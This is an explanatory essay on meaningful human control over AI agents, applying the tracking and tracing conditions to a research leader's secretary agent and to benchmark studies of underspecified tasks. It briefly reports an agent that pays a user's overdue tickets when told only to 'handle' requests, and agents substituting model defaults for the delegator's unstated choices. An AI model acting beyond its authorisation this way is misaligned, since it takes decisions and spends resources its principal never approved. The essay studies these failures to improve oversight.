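# Human control and responsibility when tasks are delegated to AI agents: applying the tracking and tracing conditions

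## The two conditions and the chain of people behind an agent

An autonomous system is under meaningful human control when its behaviour stays tied to human reasons and to a person who can fairly answer for it, even if nobody operates the system moment by moment. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has launched them. Philosophers later defined it more precisely and applied it to cars, surgical robots and, most recently, AI agents. An agent here is a language model that has tools and permissions, and that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. It may answer a manager's letters or repair a company's software, sometimes working for hours and sometimes passing parts of the job to other agents. People who delegate work to an agent need to know whether they still control that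 work, and who has to answer if it goes wrong.

### A principle in search of a theory

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, traces the term "meaningful human control" to work by the disarmament group Article 36 in 2013 and by Horowitz and Scharre in 2015. The principle held that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and therefore morally responsible for them. The term probably spread partly because it covered three separate worries among critics of autonomous weapons: that a robot could not tell a civilian from a combatant, that letting a machine decide who lives or dies was wrong in itself, and that there might be nobody to hold responsible for a war crime.

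The idea of meaningful human control is still in use. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, the International Committee of the Red Cross warned states to act now to preserve such control over the use of force. United Nations talks among 128 countries ended within days without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia had blocked formal negotiations and that the talks will continue until 2028.

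Hardly anyone could say what "meaningful human control" required of an engineer or a regulator. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a theory with two necessary conditions, which they called tracking and tracing. They argued that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because that person might only press a button whenever a light goes on. Both conditions derive from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control, which holds that people are responsible for an action only if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own.

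### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons, so that the behaviour would differ if those reasons differed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrowed this counterfactual form from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which someone knows a thing only if they would not have believed it had it been false. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) gives the everyday example of mercury in a thermometer, which moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. The paper's human example is a person who only ever accepts a new job because the salary is higher, although someone who saw just one of those moves might conclude that the person loved the work.

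Success can therefore hide a failure of tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error, even in new photographs, but turned out to be relying on the snow in the background. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in them, so the classifier would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a month of good results from an agent doesn't show what its behaviour depended on. Finding out requires seeing how it behaves when the circumstances change.

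The tracking condition covers facts as well as reasons. A weapon must detect whether children are near the target, and it must behave differently if the commander's reasons change. Neither response has to be perfect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that statistical systems can qualify, and they leave it to people to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose. For example, a hospital robot should respond to signs of distress more reliably than a shop robot.

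They also leave open which humans' reasons count, so the reasons may be a user's, a designer's or a legislator's. They accept the uncomfortable result that a weapon is under meaningful human control even when a commander uses it for advantage, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon responds to her reasons, bad as they are, and the attack is a deliberate crime for which she is culpable. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues instead that a system must track normative reasons, the considerations that really do count for or against an action, and not merely whatever happens to move the person in charge. The commander's weapon would seem to fail that requirement.

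The dispute extends well beyond war. An irritated professor might be glad if a student's complaint got lost in the post, even though she has a duty as a supervisor to read it. An agent that loses the complaint has tracked her mood, but whether it has tracked her reasons depends on which side of the dispute one takes. Anyone judging the delegation therefore has to choose a side before testing anything.

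### Why obedience is not enough

Tracking requires more than following commands. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) show this in *Meaningful human control as reason‑responsiveness* with the example of cars that switch between manual and automatic driving. Such a car slows when the driver brakes, turns when she turns the wheel, and hands back control when she touches the pedals. If following commands were enough for tracking, she would have complete control of the car.

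In 2016 a driver died when his Tesla, in "autopilot" mode, ran into a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise. The car would have stopped if he had braked in time, but its design did not adequately provide for his intention to reach his destination alive. Besides failing to detect the lorry, the car had no fallback, such as slowing down gradually and stopping in the emergency lane, for a driver who ignored repeated warnings to take the wheel.

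Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish reasons by how close they are to an action. Proximal reasons, such as the intention to brake now or steer right, are close to a single action. Distal reasons are the plans, values and duties behind many actions, such as the plan to get home safely or, further off still, a society's traffic laws. The two kinds lie on a continuous scale, where only relative position matters. A vehicle on Mars that obeys a steering command fourteen minutes late is still responding to a proximal reason. A driver can also have a distal reason without forming proximal ones, like a train passenger who plans to be in town by nine but has no view on the route. A car that brakes perfectly but doesn't follow the driver's plan for the trip tracks only her proximal reasons.

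Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a simple rule for conflicts between proximal and distal reasons, on which the system responds to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, John comes upon a wrecked car late at night and accelerates to avoid having to help. His car overrides him and pulls over, because the legal duty to rescue outranks his wish to get home. They do not advocate such cars. A different rule could give more weight to the driver's freedom, and which rule to adopt is a normative question on which reasonable people may differ. The example does show that a system can override the person at the controls and still track human reasons, in this case those of the lawmakers. It also explains their conclusion that more automation can sometimes mean more human control.

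### Tracing

The tracing condition requires that the system's behaviour can be traced to at least one person who understands what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it. The idea is familiar from drunk driving. The driver may be unable to control anything at the moment of the crash, but people still hold him responsible. They trace his responsibility to his choice to drink, which he made when he was sober and knew that he would be driving.

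Tracing a drunk driver's accident leads back to the same person at an earlier moment, but tracing an accident involving a machine leads through several people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot ought to check beforehand whether he can do what he may have to do from the cockpit. If he doesn't check and finds himself locked in, the accident traces to his neglect. Yet he also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed in a way he could not have noticed, the accident traces to that person instead. Designers also have a duty to give users a system that they can check without undue difficulty.

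The tracing condition requires the same person to understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its use. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's cases, the programmers know a weapon's limits very well but think responsibility for its use belongs to the commanders. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody has both kinds of understanding and the condition fails. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio find the same pattern in driving, where a manufacturer shifts responsibility to drivers through terms and conditions while the drivers think the car is more capable than it is. Any resulting harm may fall into a responsibility gap, where nobody seems to meet the conditions for being held responsible. The condition's main purpose, more than finding a culprit, is to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to step in before harm occurs.

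### What an agent consists of, and who is behind it

To apply either condition, we need to know what the system consists of. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a useful breakdown. The central component is the model, usually a large language model, which interprets the task and works out the steps. The software around it supplies the standing instructions that define the agent's role, passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. Tools let the agent act on other systems, such as by writing a file, querying a database, sending a message or making a payment. Memory holds information from earlier exchanges or outside sources. Permissions determine what the agent may see, use or change, and other controls can require a person's approval or block an unsafe step. A log records what the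 agent did.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is its freedom to decide how to proceed, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent told to use its own judgment but allowed only to read files has a lot of autonomy and little power to change anything. One that follows a fixed script for issuing refunds has little autonomy but more power to change things. The distinction matters for control because an instruction not to use a tool works only if the model follows it, whereas removing access to the tool works regardless.

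Three roles recur in the chain of people. The developer trains the model, the deployer builds or runs the product or service around it, and the user gives it a task. One company may hold all three roles, but they are often held by different parties. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented thirty widely used agents, nearly all of which relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. A firm that sells an agent may therefore have played no part in training its model. IMDA further divides the work within a deploying organisation among the leaders who decide what agents may be used for, the product teams, the security staff and the employees who use the result. Vendors and the hosts of external tools may also be involved from outside the organisation. The delegator, the person or organisation whose task the agent is carrying out, is often the user but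 can also be the user's employer.

### What changes when the account leaves the road

Weapons and cars have a purpose that someone fixed in advance. Engineers of automated cars define an "operational design domain", a list of the roads, obstacles, weather and other conditions in which the automation is meant to function. A human driver is responsible outside those conditions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose extending the idea to moral limits, so that the domain also covers what a system ought and ought not to do there. Such a list is hard even to start for a personal AI assistant. In *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025) point to what a good human assistant does for an executive, such as keeping the diary, answering letters, arranging visas, doing background research and perhaps buying a forgotten present.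 They ask who decides how large that domain is and which duties apply within it. They see no existing standard for assessing such an AI assistant.

Their objection is strong against the product as a whole but weaker against a particular delegation, since a person who hands over only her correspondence has already set a rough boundary. That is a good reason to judge each delegation separately.

Instructions to an agent also differ from a press on a brake pedal because a sentence in ordinary English may leave much more to interpret. Staufer and colleagues included an agent in their index only if it could handle under-specified instructions and pursue high-level goals, such as "make money". The agent also decides how to carry out the task. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes how agents given the same request may use different sequences of tools from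 one run to the next (a run lasts from when the agent receives a task until it finishes or is stopped), backtrack after a failure, and split up the task in ways the delegator never anticipated. A delegator who has watched one run go well has therefore seen only one of the ways the agent might do the task.

Like AI agents, human subordinates interpret vague requests and choose their own methods, and offices have long managed them. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that the comparison fails because distal reasons reach employees and agents differently. A new employee learns these reasons through training, colleagues and conversation, and a manager can ask whether she sees why something matters. An agent has no such professional upbringing, and talking to it is not guaranteed to change how it behaves next time. The delegator therefore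 has to make explicit the reasons that an employee would have absorbed.

The running example is a secretary agent that handles professional correspondence for the leader of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines low-priority requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It works continuously and handles dozens of items an hour. Her correspondents include students, collaborators, journalists and administrators, to whom she owes different degrees of confidentiality. If she approved every decision, at forty items an hour she would have 320 to review in an eight-hour day, and writing the letters herself would be quicker. If she only checks the general pattern occasionally, she keeps the benefit of delegating but doesn't see enough detail to tell whether her commitments are being kept.

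Both conditions apply here. For tracking, the reason to send this draft is proximal, and the confidentiality of unpublished work is distal. There can be a reasonable local reason for each message the agent sends, even as its behavior drifts away from her commitments over a week. For tracing, she knows what she owes her students but may not know what the agent does with an attachment, while the developer knows the model's weaknesses but nothing about her students. This agent could easily be set up so that nobody in the chain understands both the system and the obligations to her students, even if no one is careless.

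Someone judging such a delegation can follow roughly the order in which the work unfolds. They can start with the delegator's reasons, stated before the agent begins in what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. They can then test what the agent does with a vague instruction and check whether it still follows those reasons throughout a long run. After that, they can decide where a person should approve or interrupt, and trace the reasons and the authority into any work the agent hands to other agents. These steps mostly concern the tracking condition. The next steps concern the tracing condition: finding someone in the chain who understands enough, reading the logs to reconstruct what happened, and deciding who must answer for it. Finally, they can test the whole procedure against real mishaps.

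## Stating the delegator's reasons before the agent starts

Checking whether an agent tracks its delegator's reasons requires knowing what those reasons are. The leader of the research group therefore has to write hers down before she gives the secretary agent her letters. Baum and colleagues regard writing them down as itself a form of control. They hold that most of a person's control over an agent comes before it acts or after it has finished.

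### Why control moves to before and after the run

Sheridan's theory of supervisory control describes what people still do once a machine runs a process they used to run themselves. The supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors its work, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long, because attention drifts and anomalies come to look normal. It also uses up the time delegation was meant to save. Planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards therefore matter more.

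Baum and colleagues turn this into a cycle. The delegator writes down the conditions under which the agent is to act, the agent works under them, and she then inspects what it did and revises the conditions. She can still intervene during the run, but she decides in advance which events will require it.

The normative agenda is the document the delegator writes and revises. It doesn't have to be complete, and it couldn't be, because she will discover some of her commitments only when a case tests them. She writes down what she can, in a form that the agent can follow and that she can later check and amend. The agenda also commits her, because a student who has lost out can point to it and ask why she set the agent up that way.

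### An agenda for the secretary agent

Baum and colleagues expect four kinds of content in an agenda. Purposes are what the agent should pursue, with an order of priority in case they conflict. Authorisation boundaries mark which actions, tools, data and correspondents are open to the agent. Considerations are the distal reasons, such as values, role duties and institutional norms, that should guide it where the rules don't settle a case. Escalation triggers are the conditions under which it must hand a matter to a person. For the research-group leader, a short agenda might look like this:

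| Content | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Keep my correspondence moving and protect my time for research. Supervising my students comes before both. |
| Authorisation boundaries | You may sort my mail, answer routine questions, offer meetings in free slots and decline requests from journalists. You may not send manuscripts or data to anyone, or accept anything that involves money. |
| Considerations | Unpublished work belongs to the whole group and stays confidential. Students often write at short notice, and I don't hold that against them. I decline media requests because they take time from research. |
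| Escalation triggers | Ask me before answering a complaint or anyone in distress. Ask me if two of my commitments conflict and the choice would be hard to undo. Tell me once you have turned down two students in a week. |

The rule about two students addresses a danger that Baum and colleagues describe. In their example, a secretary agent declines each meeting for a reason that is sound in that case, such as a taken slot or a marginal topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the refusals fall mostly on them. A weekly count would cause alarm even though no single refusal would.

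Wherever possible, software permissions should also enforce boundaries, so the agent should have no access to the manuscripts at all. Considerations can't be enforced this way, because they are useful only if the agent weighs them.

They also need to come with the reasons behind them. The leader normally declines media requests, but she would want to hear from an old collaborator who now writes for a newspaper. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible, meaning that a new fact can overturn a sound conclusion. The agent can't tell from a rule to decline journalists that the collaborator is different, but it might be able to tell from the reason behind the rule. Baum and colleagues therefore object to any agenda that reduces reasons to a list of rules. They also want the delegator to mark where she is still unsure, since she may not know how much weight a commitment deserves until she sees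 it applied.

Much of what she needs to state comes with her job. She is expected to keep information confidential because she belongs to an institution, and to give students priority because she supervises them. These defaults save her a lot of writing, but she may not notice when they hide a decision. For example, if her personal standard of confidentiality is stricter than her institution's, she has to choose which one the agent should follow.

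Software engineers have run into the same problem. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, a 2026 paper on requirements engineering, describes agents whose authority, memory and escalation conditions remain implicit in prompts, tool definitions and scripts. It proposes an "Agentic Delegation Policy" covering purpose, graduated authority, information and memory, coordination, assurance and later changes. It also considers whether a job needs an agent at all, and finds one justified for work with clinical notes and insurers' letters but not for code review, where the rules are explicit and ambiguity is low. Memory is a useful addition to the four kinds of content. The secretary agent's agenda should include how long the agent may keep what a student has told it in confidence.

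### Four design properties and three obstacles

An agenda does for one delegation roughly what a moral operational design domain, with its list of moral limits, is meant to do for a whole system. Such a domain can also specify reasons the system should disregard. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, gives the example of a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but many people would hesitate to let the car refuse. The domain could keep the car off lawns, except in emergencies, and also prevent it from refusing a destination on moral grounds.

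An explicit domain of this kind is the first of four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require of a system under meaningful human control. Kuilman and colleagues try all four on personal AI assistants and restate them as follows:

- The user knows the positive and negative duties that the assistant should observe. The original property was the explicit moral design domain.
- The user can understand the assistant's course of action and ask about it. Originally, people and system needed compatible pictures of the system and its context.
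- The user, or someone else, can observe the assistant's decisions and intervene. Originally, the relevant people needed the ability and authority to control the system.
- The user learns where the assistant's course is leading and with what consequences. Originally, each action had to have an explicit link to people aware of their responsibility.

The last restatement is weaker than the original because a user could be fully informed of the consequences and still believe that the company must answer for them. The tracing condition should rule out that misunderstanding. The leader of the research group can fix this by signing the agenda and stating in it that she answers for what the agent sends.

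Kuilman and colleagues doubt that designers can build to these properties. One of the three obstacles they give is that an assistant's duties have no fixed domain. They imagine an assistant that negotiates a job for its user and accepts an offer that pays well but has no long-term prospects. If every assistant bargains greedily, some users will lose out to the rest. But if the assistant also has to serve social welfare, it may serve its own user less well, and the user can disown a bad result by saying the assistant was acting for the greater good. A better agenda can address the part of this problem that concerns one user, who can write that prospects matter more than salary and that the assistant must not mislead the employer. An agenda for a single assistant cannot settle how thousands of assistants affect one another, which is a matter for regulators or the companies that supply them.

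Another obstacle is deciding which preferences the assistant should serve. What people say they want can differ from what they choose, and both can differ from what they would want with more time and knowledge. An assistant that serves these informed preferences might get better results, but it is harder to understand. When it departs from its user's present wishes, she can't easily tell whether it has good reason to or has made a mistake. Kuilman and colleagues worry that users will accept bad outcomes because they assume the assistant knows better. An assistant that serves only present wishes is easier to understand, but it may keep its user in poor routines and miss changes in what she wants.

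A better agenda helps a good deal here. The research-group leader can tell the agent to act on what she has written and to send her a separate note if it infers that she would prefer something else. She then gets the agent's guess about her deeper wishes as a proposal she can refuse. This is somewhat less convenient, and she has to read the notes, but she doesn't have to wonder whether the agent is acting on what she wrote or on its guess.

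The remaining obstacle, and the one that wording can do least about, is that other people's interests may shape an assistant. Kuilman and colleagues give the example of an assistant that leaves certain flights out of a user's travel options because the interests of a majority outweigh her wish to arrive quickly. They point out that such an assistant may be under meaningful human control, but not hers. Even if she clearly writes "book the fastest flight", she may never see it. Her agenda is only one of the influences on the agent, and the developer and deployer control others. She needs to know about those influences and be able to choose another product. A milder version of the problem, which Baum and colleagues acknowledge, is that employers, funders and regulators limit what a delegator may put in her agenda, but she usually at least knows about those limits.

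### When the reasons do not settle the choice

Even when the agenda is clear, the agent serves only the leader's reasons, and those reasons are good, they may not determine a single right action. Kozlovski calls this underdetermination and borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Neither need be better than the other, yet they don't seem exactly equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the matter, and for most people torn between the two it wouldn't.

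Underdetermination arises when, of two options, neither is better and they aren't equally good. The lack of a common unit of measurement isn't enough to cause it. We have no unit of justice, but we can still say that an immigration policy that rejects applicants because of their names is less just than one with fair quotas. Kozlovski argues that underdetermination is common, in small choices as well as large ones.

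That is a difficulty for the tracking condition, which on Kozlovski's reading requires a system to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the result. Limiting the system to normative reasons, as Veluwenkamp proposes, doesn't help, since good reasons can favour both law and the clarinet. A moral design domain rules out some options but may leave several. Kozlovski also rejects Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale of proximal and distal reasons as a solution, because it would have to give each reason a numerical value that may not exist. An officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages might reasonably negotiate with the mutineers or punish them, and trying to calculate the one best response would be absurd.

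The complaint about numbers seems slightly unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, whose scale only has to rank reasons by how close they are to the action. But ranking them doesn't solve the problem either. If a student urgently needs the research leader on the day a funder expects a report, the leader's duties to the student and to the funder are both distal, and the agent can't work out which should take priority from how far each is from booking a meeting.

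An agent can still meet the tracking condition in such cases by keeping to the options that the delegator's reasons allow and dropping one when a decisive objection appears. But it can't find her choice among the remaining options, because she hasn't made one. If it always gives the slot to the funder, that habit comes from the model or its instructions, not from her.

Kozlovski describes two ways people get past such a point, and leaves open whether either can be built into the theory. One is to make a vague term more precise, even somewhat arbitrarily. For example, the leader might decide that a request is urgent if it can't wait two working days. The other comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that a person can give herself a new reason by committing to one of the options. The leader might resolve that a student's urgent request comes before a funder's report, whatever the funder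 thinks.

An agenda is a good place for both. Until she writes the commitment down, the agent has nothing to track. A written commitment also improves explanations. Kozlovski imagines a system that recommends a banana over a pear "because of its creaminess", which is a reason to choose the banana but not a reason to prefer it to the pear. If the commitment is in the agenda, the funder who asks why the student came first can get an answer. But this works only for conflicts that she foresees, and only if the commitment is hers. A developer's default could settle the same conflict just as firmly, but the choice would then be the developer's.

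She could instead have the agent refer every undetermined choice to her. Kozlovski notes that a system that never decides such cases may be of little use if they are common. At forty items an hour, they probably are common, so the sample agenda limits referral to choices that would be hard to undo.

### Whose reasons the agent is tracking

Veluwenkamp (2022) raises a different difficulty, which would remain even if the reasons always settled the choice. Some reasons are agent-relative: they refer to the person who has them. If I should visit a woman because she is my mother, a stranger does not share that reason. Other reasons are agent-neutral. If I should visit her because the visit would produce happiness, anyone who could produce as much happiness has the same reason. Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

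Suppose a self-driving car responds perfectly to agent-neutral reasons. The operator, the designer and everyone else share those reasons, so we can't tell who controls the car, or who is responsible for what it does, from the fact that it tracks them. Defenders of the theory had hoped tracking would help identify those people.

Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses. Defenders can deny that reasons are agent-neutral, which means disagreeing with a large part of moral philosophy. They can let the system track whatever motivates people, since motives always belong to someone, but then they can no longer rely on the theories of responsibility they built on. Or they can stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use the tracing condition instead, which Veluwenkamp prefers.

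Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons in an agenda belong to the delegator because of her roles. She has a duty of confidentiality as a member of her institution and a duty of mentorship as the supervisor of these particular students. Even if confidentiality ultimately rests on reasons that everybody shares, it is in this agenda because of her position. They accept that the reply covers only cases with a delegator who has such a role.

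The reply works better for some entries than for others. Her duty to her own students identifies her, because nobody else supervises them. But the confidentiality rule also binds the professor next door, so it doesn't identify her. An agent that keeps the group's work secret is responding to a reason they both have. We know the agent is hers because she wrote the agenda and set the agent to work, and we would know that without studying its behaviour.

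This is clearer with a private user, such as a retired man who asks an agent to sell his sofa and book a week by the sea. He may have roles in a loose sense, and if his grandchildren are coming, their safety is a reason he has as their grandfather. But most of what matters to the task is either a preference, such as a room with a view, or a duty that binds everyone, such as not lying to the buyer about the sofa's condition. He has no professional role that makes these reasons his or supplies the defaults that saved the research leader so much writing. The developer's defaults will probably fill in whatever he leaves out.

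The retired man's authorisation is a more promising link between him and the agent. Mateescu argues in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* that delegation is legitimate only if users can determine which activities they hand over and can suspend, change or withdraw the agent's authority. Using a product or accepting its general terms isn't enough. Mateescu also asks for clear limits, such as a spending cap or a point at which the agent must seek fresh permission. The retired man could allow the agent £900 for the holiday and require it to ask before it signs him up for anything that renews.

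This identifies him as the delegator even if none of his reasons are agent-relative. But it does so through something he did rather than through what the agent tracks, so it favours Veluwenkamp's preferred option over the role-based reply. In practice, this means only that the agenda should record who authorised it, and that someone judging the delegation should not try to infer that person from the agent's good behaviour.

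### Points on which the delegator has no view

A former student, now at another university, writes to ask whether the group is still working on a certain problem. The agenda makes unpublished work confidential, but the leader has never considered whether that includes the topic of the work. The agent has to handle the message somehow, and even a polite refusal may reveal the answer.

In the clash between the student and the funder, she knew her reasons, but they didn't settle the matter. Here she might settle it in a minute if anyone asked her. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes delegation as a translation in which the agent turns a person's recorded mandate into its own intentions, and warns that these may differ from what the person meant. In the former student's case, there is no original meaning for the agent to get wrong, so the agent supplies one.

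Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that agents constantly make choices their instructions leave open, and that this can leave humans in control in name only. The argument concerns military agents that combine sensor data, reports and intercepted messages. A commander might tell such an agent that a hostage is on one of several trucks and ask which one. The agent then chooses which sensors to use and which data to trust, breaks the order into sub-goals, reorders them as things change, and draws on its memory of earlier episodes. Developers can write explicit rules about when the agent must consult a human, but a language model still interprets those rules.

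Davidovic proposes as a minimum standard that human judgement must be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened. If neither the commander's intention nor the developer's can explain why the agent singled out this truck, the standard isn't met, even if a person approves the strike at the end. Davidovic compares that person to a prosecutor who charges a suspect in good faith after a police officer has withheld video supporting the suspect's alibi.

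One could object that people already exercised their judgement when they designed and tested the system. Baum and colleagues could say the same about the agenda. Davidovic accepts that humans needn't decide every step, but replies that when their judgement is too far removed from the outcome, it no longer secures safety or responsibility, which were the reasons for wanting it. Davidovic considers how far is too far to be one of the most important questions in the debate.

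The distance is shorter for a secretary agent. Davidovic limits the conclusion to a subset of agents in lethal settings, where speed and the volume of data rule out real-time human oversight, and allows that other agents may remain compatible with human control. A letter can usually wait an hour, so the leader can add a line to her agenda telling the agent to draft a reply and leave it for her whenever her notes don't cover a question. She can then form a view before anything goes out.

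But she faces the same problem of interpretation as the commander. The new line works only if the model recognises that her notes don't cover the question. If it interprets "unpublished work" as manuscripts and data, it will miss the gap and tell the former student about the topic. Davidovic recommends some safeguards that don't depend on a language model's interpretation, and a better agenda can include them. For example, ordinary software can hold every message to an address outside the university without interpreting "confidential". Such a rule will stop many harmless letters, so she would have to save it for the risks she cares about most. It also can't protect her against kinds of problems she never thought of.

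Baum and colleagues would add that she can find the mistake when she inspects the run, and then amend the agenda. That gives her control over the next such letter, but not over the one already sent, where the model's reading, not her judgement, decided the matter.

Baum and colleagues also concede that an agenda can create an illusion of control. An organisation may keep tidy agendas and review records that satisfy a regulator while the agent behaves much as it would have without them. Improving the wording doesn't solve this, because a well-written agenda makes the illusion more convincing. If no available mechanism can make the agent respond to the agenda, it is only a statement of intent, and for high-risk uses they would delay deployment until one is available. The delegator can test whether the agent responds by changing a line of the agenda and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes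 accordingly.

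## Testing what an agent does with a vague instruction

Changing a line of the agenda shows whether an agent responds to a reason that the delegator has written down. But many of her instructions will depend on reasons she left out because she was in a hurry or thought them obvious. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and its context together don't settle which actions the user wants. So the same request can be underspecified for one agent but not for another. "Book the usual room", for example, is underspecified unless the agent can look up last month's bookings.

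In one example, a user tells an agent to "handle" some requests, and the agent pays the user's overdue tickets. The user might have wanted to pay them, refuse to pay, or only hear about them. The agent should have listed the requests and asked the user what to do.

An agent given a vague instruction can ask for clarification, state an assumption and proceed, or proceed without noticing that anything is missing. Any of these may lead to the action the delegator wanted, so she can't tell from the result alone which one the agent did.

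### Why a lucky guess is not tracking

Suppose the leader of the research group writes to her secretary agent: "Find Jonas an hour with me this week." Her diary has two free hours, one on Tuesday morning and one on Friday afternoon. The agent books Tuesday. She is pleased, because Jonas has a fellowship application due on Thursday and she wanted to go through it with him first. But she hadn't told the agent about the application, and there was nothing about it in her diary or mailbox.

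To find out whether the booking depended on her reason, a tester runs the task again with a different reason. This time Jonas is waiting for laboratory results that arrive on Thursday, and she wants to discuss them with him, so only Friday will do. The instruction, the diary and the mailbox stay the same. A colleague plays the leader and, if the agent asks, answers according to the reason being tested. The tester uses a copy of the mailbox so no real messages go out.

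| What the agent does | Application due Thursday | Results arrive Thursday | Does the booking track her reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the meeting must come before or after anything | Tuesday | Friday | Yes |
| Books the earliest slot and tells her it assumed she wanted that | Tuesday | Tuesday | No, though she can correct it if she reads the note in time |
| Books the earliest slot without comment | Tuesday | Tuesday | No |

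An agent that always books the earliest slot gets the first version right, but it would have booked Tuesday whatever she wanted. If nine in ten of her students' requests are urgent, it will be right nine times in ten, and she may well conclude that it understands her.

An agent that chooses at random is harder to detect, so the tester has to repeat the pair. If the agent picks Tuesday with probability *p* regardless of her reason, its chance of getting both versions right is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most a quarter. Its chance of getting five pairs in a row right is less than one in a thousand.

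In this example only she knows the reason, so the agent can track it only by asking. A test with only such cases would favour an agent that asks about everything. The tester should therefore add a version in which Jonas mentioned the deadline in last week's email, so that a good agent would find it and book Tuesday without asking her. Another version should make either slot suit her, so that a question would waste her time. Finally, the tester can change a detail that isn't a reason for choosing either slot, such as the student's name, and check that the booking stays the same.

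An agent can rely on a sensible default and still track the leader's reasons. A human secretary who knew nothing about Jonas might also book the first free hour, and nobody would accuse him of ignoring his employer's reasons. Whether the agent is tracking her reasons depends on where the default comes from and whether the agent drops it when it learns of a reason to. If the leader has said that students should get the earliest slot, the agent is tracking that more distal reason even when it knows nothing about this particular meeting. It should still drop the default once Jonas's email mentions Thursday's results. If the default came from the model and the leader has never heard of it, it matches her wishes only by luck, even if it does so regularly.

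The tester also has to decide which reasons to vary. An agent needn't respond to every reason she could have, only to those that might plausibly arise in her work. Choosing these takes judgement, and someone who knows the job will choose better than someone who knows only the software.

Stating an assumption is more useful in some tasks than in others. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) treat clarifying questions as support for a person's agency, but accept that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and prefer an immediate answer based on assumptions. Acting on an assumption suits a draft that the leader will read anyway, but it suits the meeting less well, because Jonas will already have his invitation by the time she reads the note.

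### What agents do when information is missing

Several research groups have done something similar on a large scale, by removing a piece of information from a task that agents can do and seeing what happens. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study published in February by the company Scale AI, produced 285 such variants. The researchers removed goals (what to produce), constraints (thresholds and rules), inputs (which file or system to use) or context (background knowledge, such as what "the team" refers to). One original task was to calculate each employee's earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The variant still named both files and the columns of the finished spreadsheet, but no longer mentioned the calculation.

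The tasks came from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real code. Models from late 2025 attempted each variant three times, both with and without a tool for asking the user. Another language model played the user. It had access to the original task, answered questions about the missing information and told the agent to use its best judgement about anything else.

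On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% of the original tasks but only 47% of the variants, or 78% of the variants when it could ask questions. Asking helped less in the simulated office, where the average across models fell from 66% to 30% and recovered only to 37%. All these figures somewhat overstate the models' performance, because Pu and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the three attempts worked.

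The models differed widely in how often they asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs on MCP-Atlas, whereas Gemini 3 Flash asked in half of its runs there and in none on SWE-Bench Pro. Asking often helped GPT-5.2 on the code repairs, where its score rose from 69% to 91%, slightly higher than on the original tasks. In the simulated office, it asked in 87% of runs but gained only 6.5 points.

Pu and colleagues also sorted the variants by what happened when the agents had nobody to ask. They called a variant "outcome-critical" if every attempt failed, "benign" if the agents reliably succeeded, and "divergent" if at least one attempt succeeded but the attempts ended differently. Lucky guesses are easiest to see in the divergent variants. An agent that has the same information each time and succeeds only once in three attempts hasn't found out what the user wanted. Yet by the one-in-three standard,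 Opus 4.5 solved 73% of the divergent variants on MCP-Atlas without asking anyone.

The agent's success on the benign variants is harder to interpret. The agent may have worked out the missing detail from the files, or its usual choice may have happened to match the right answer. To tell these apart, a tester would have to change the detail, as with Jonas's meeting, but Pu and colleagues only removed it.

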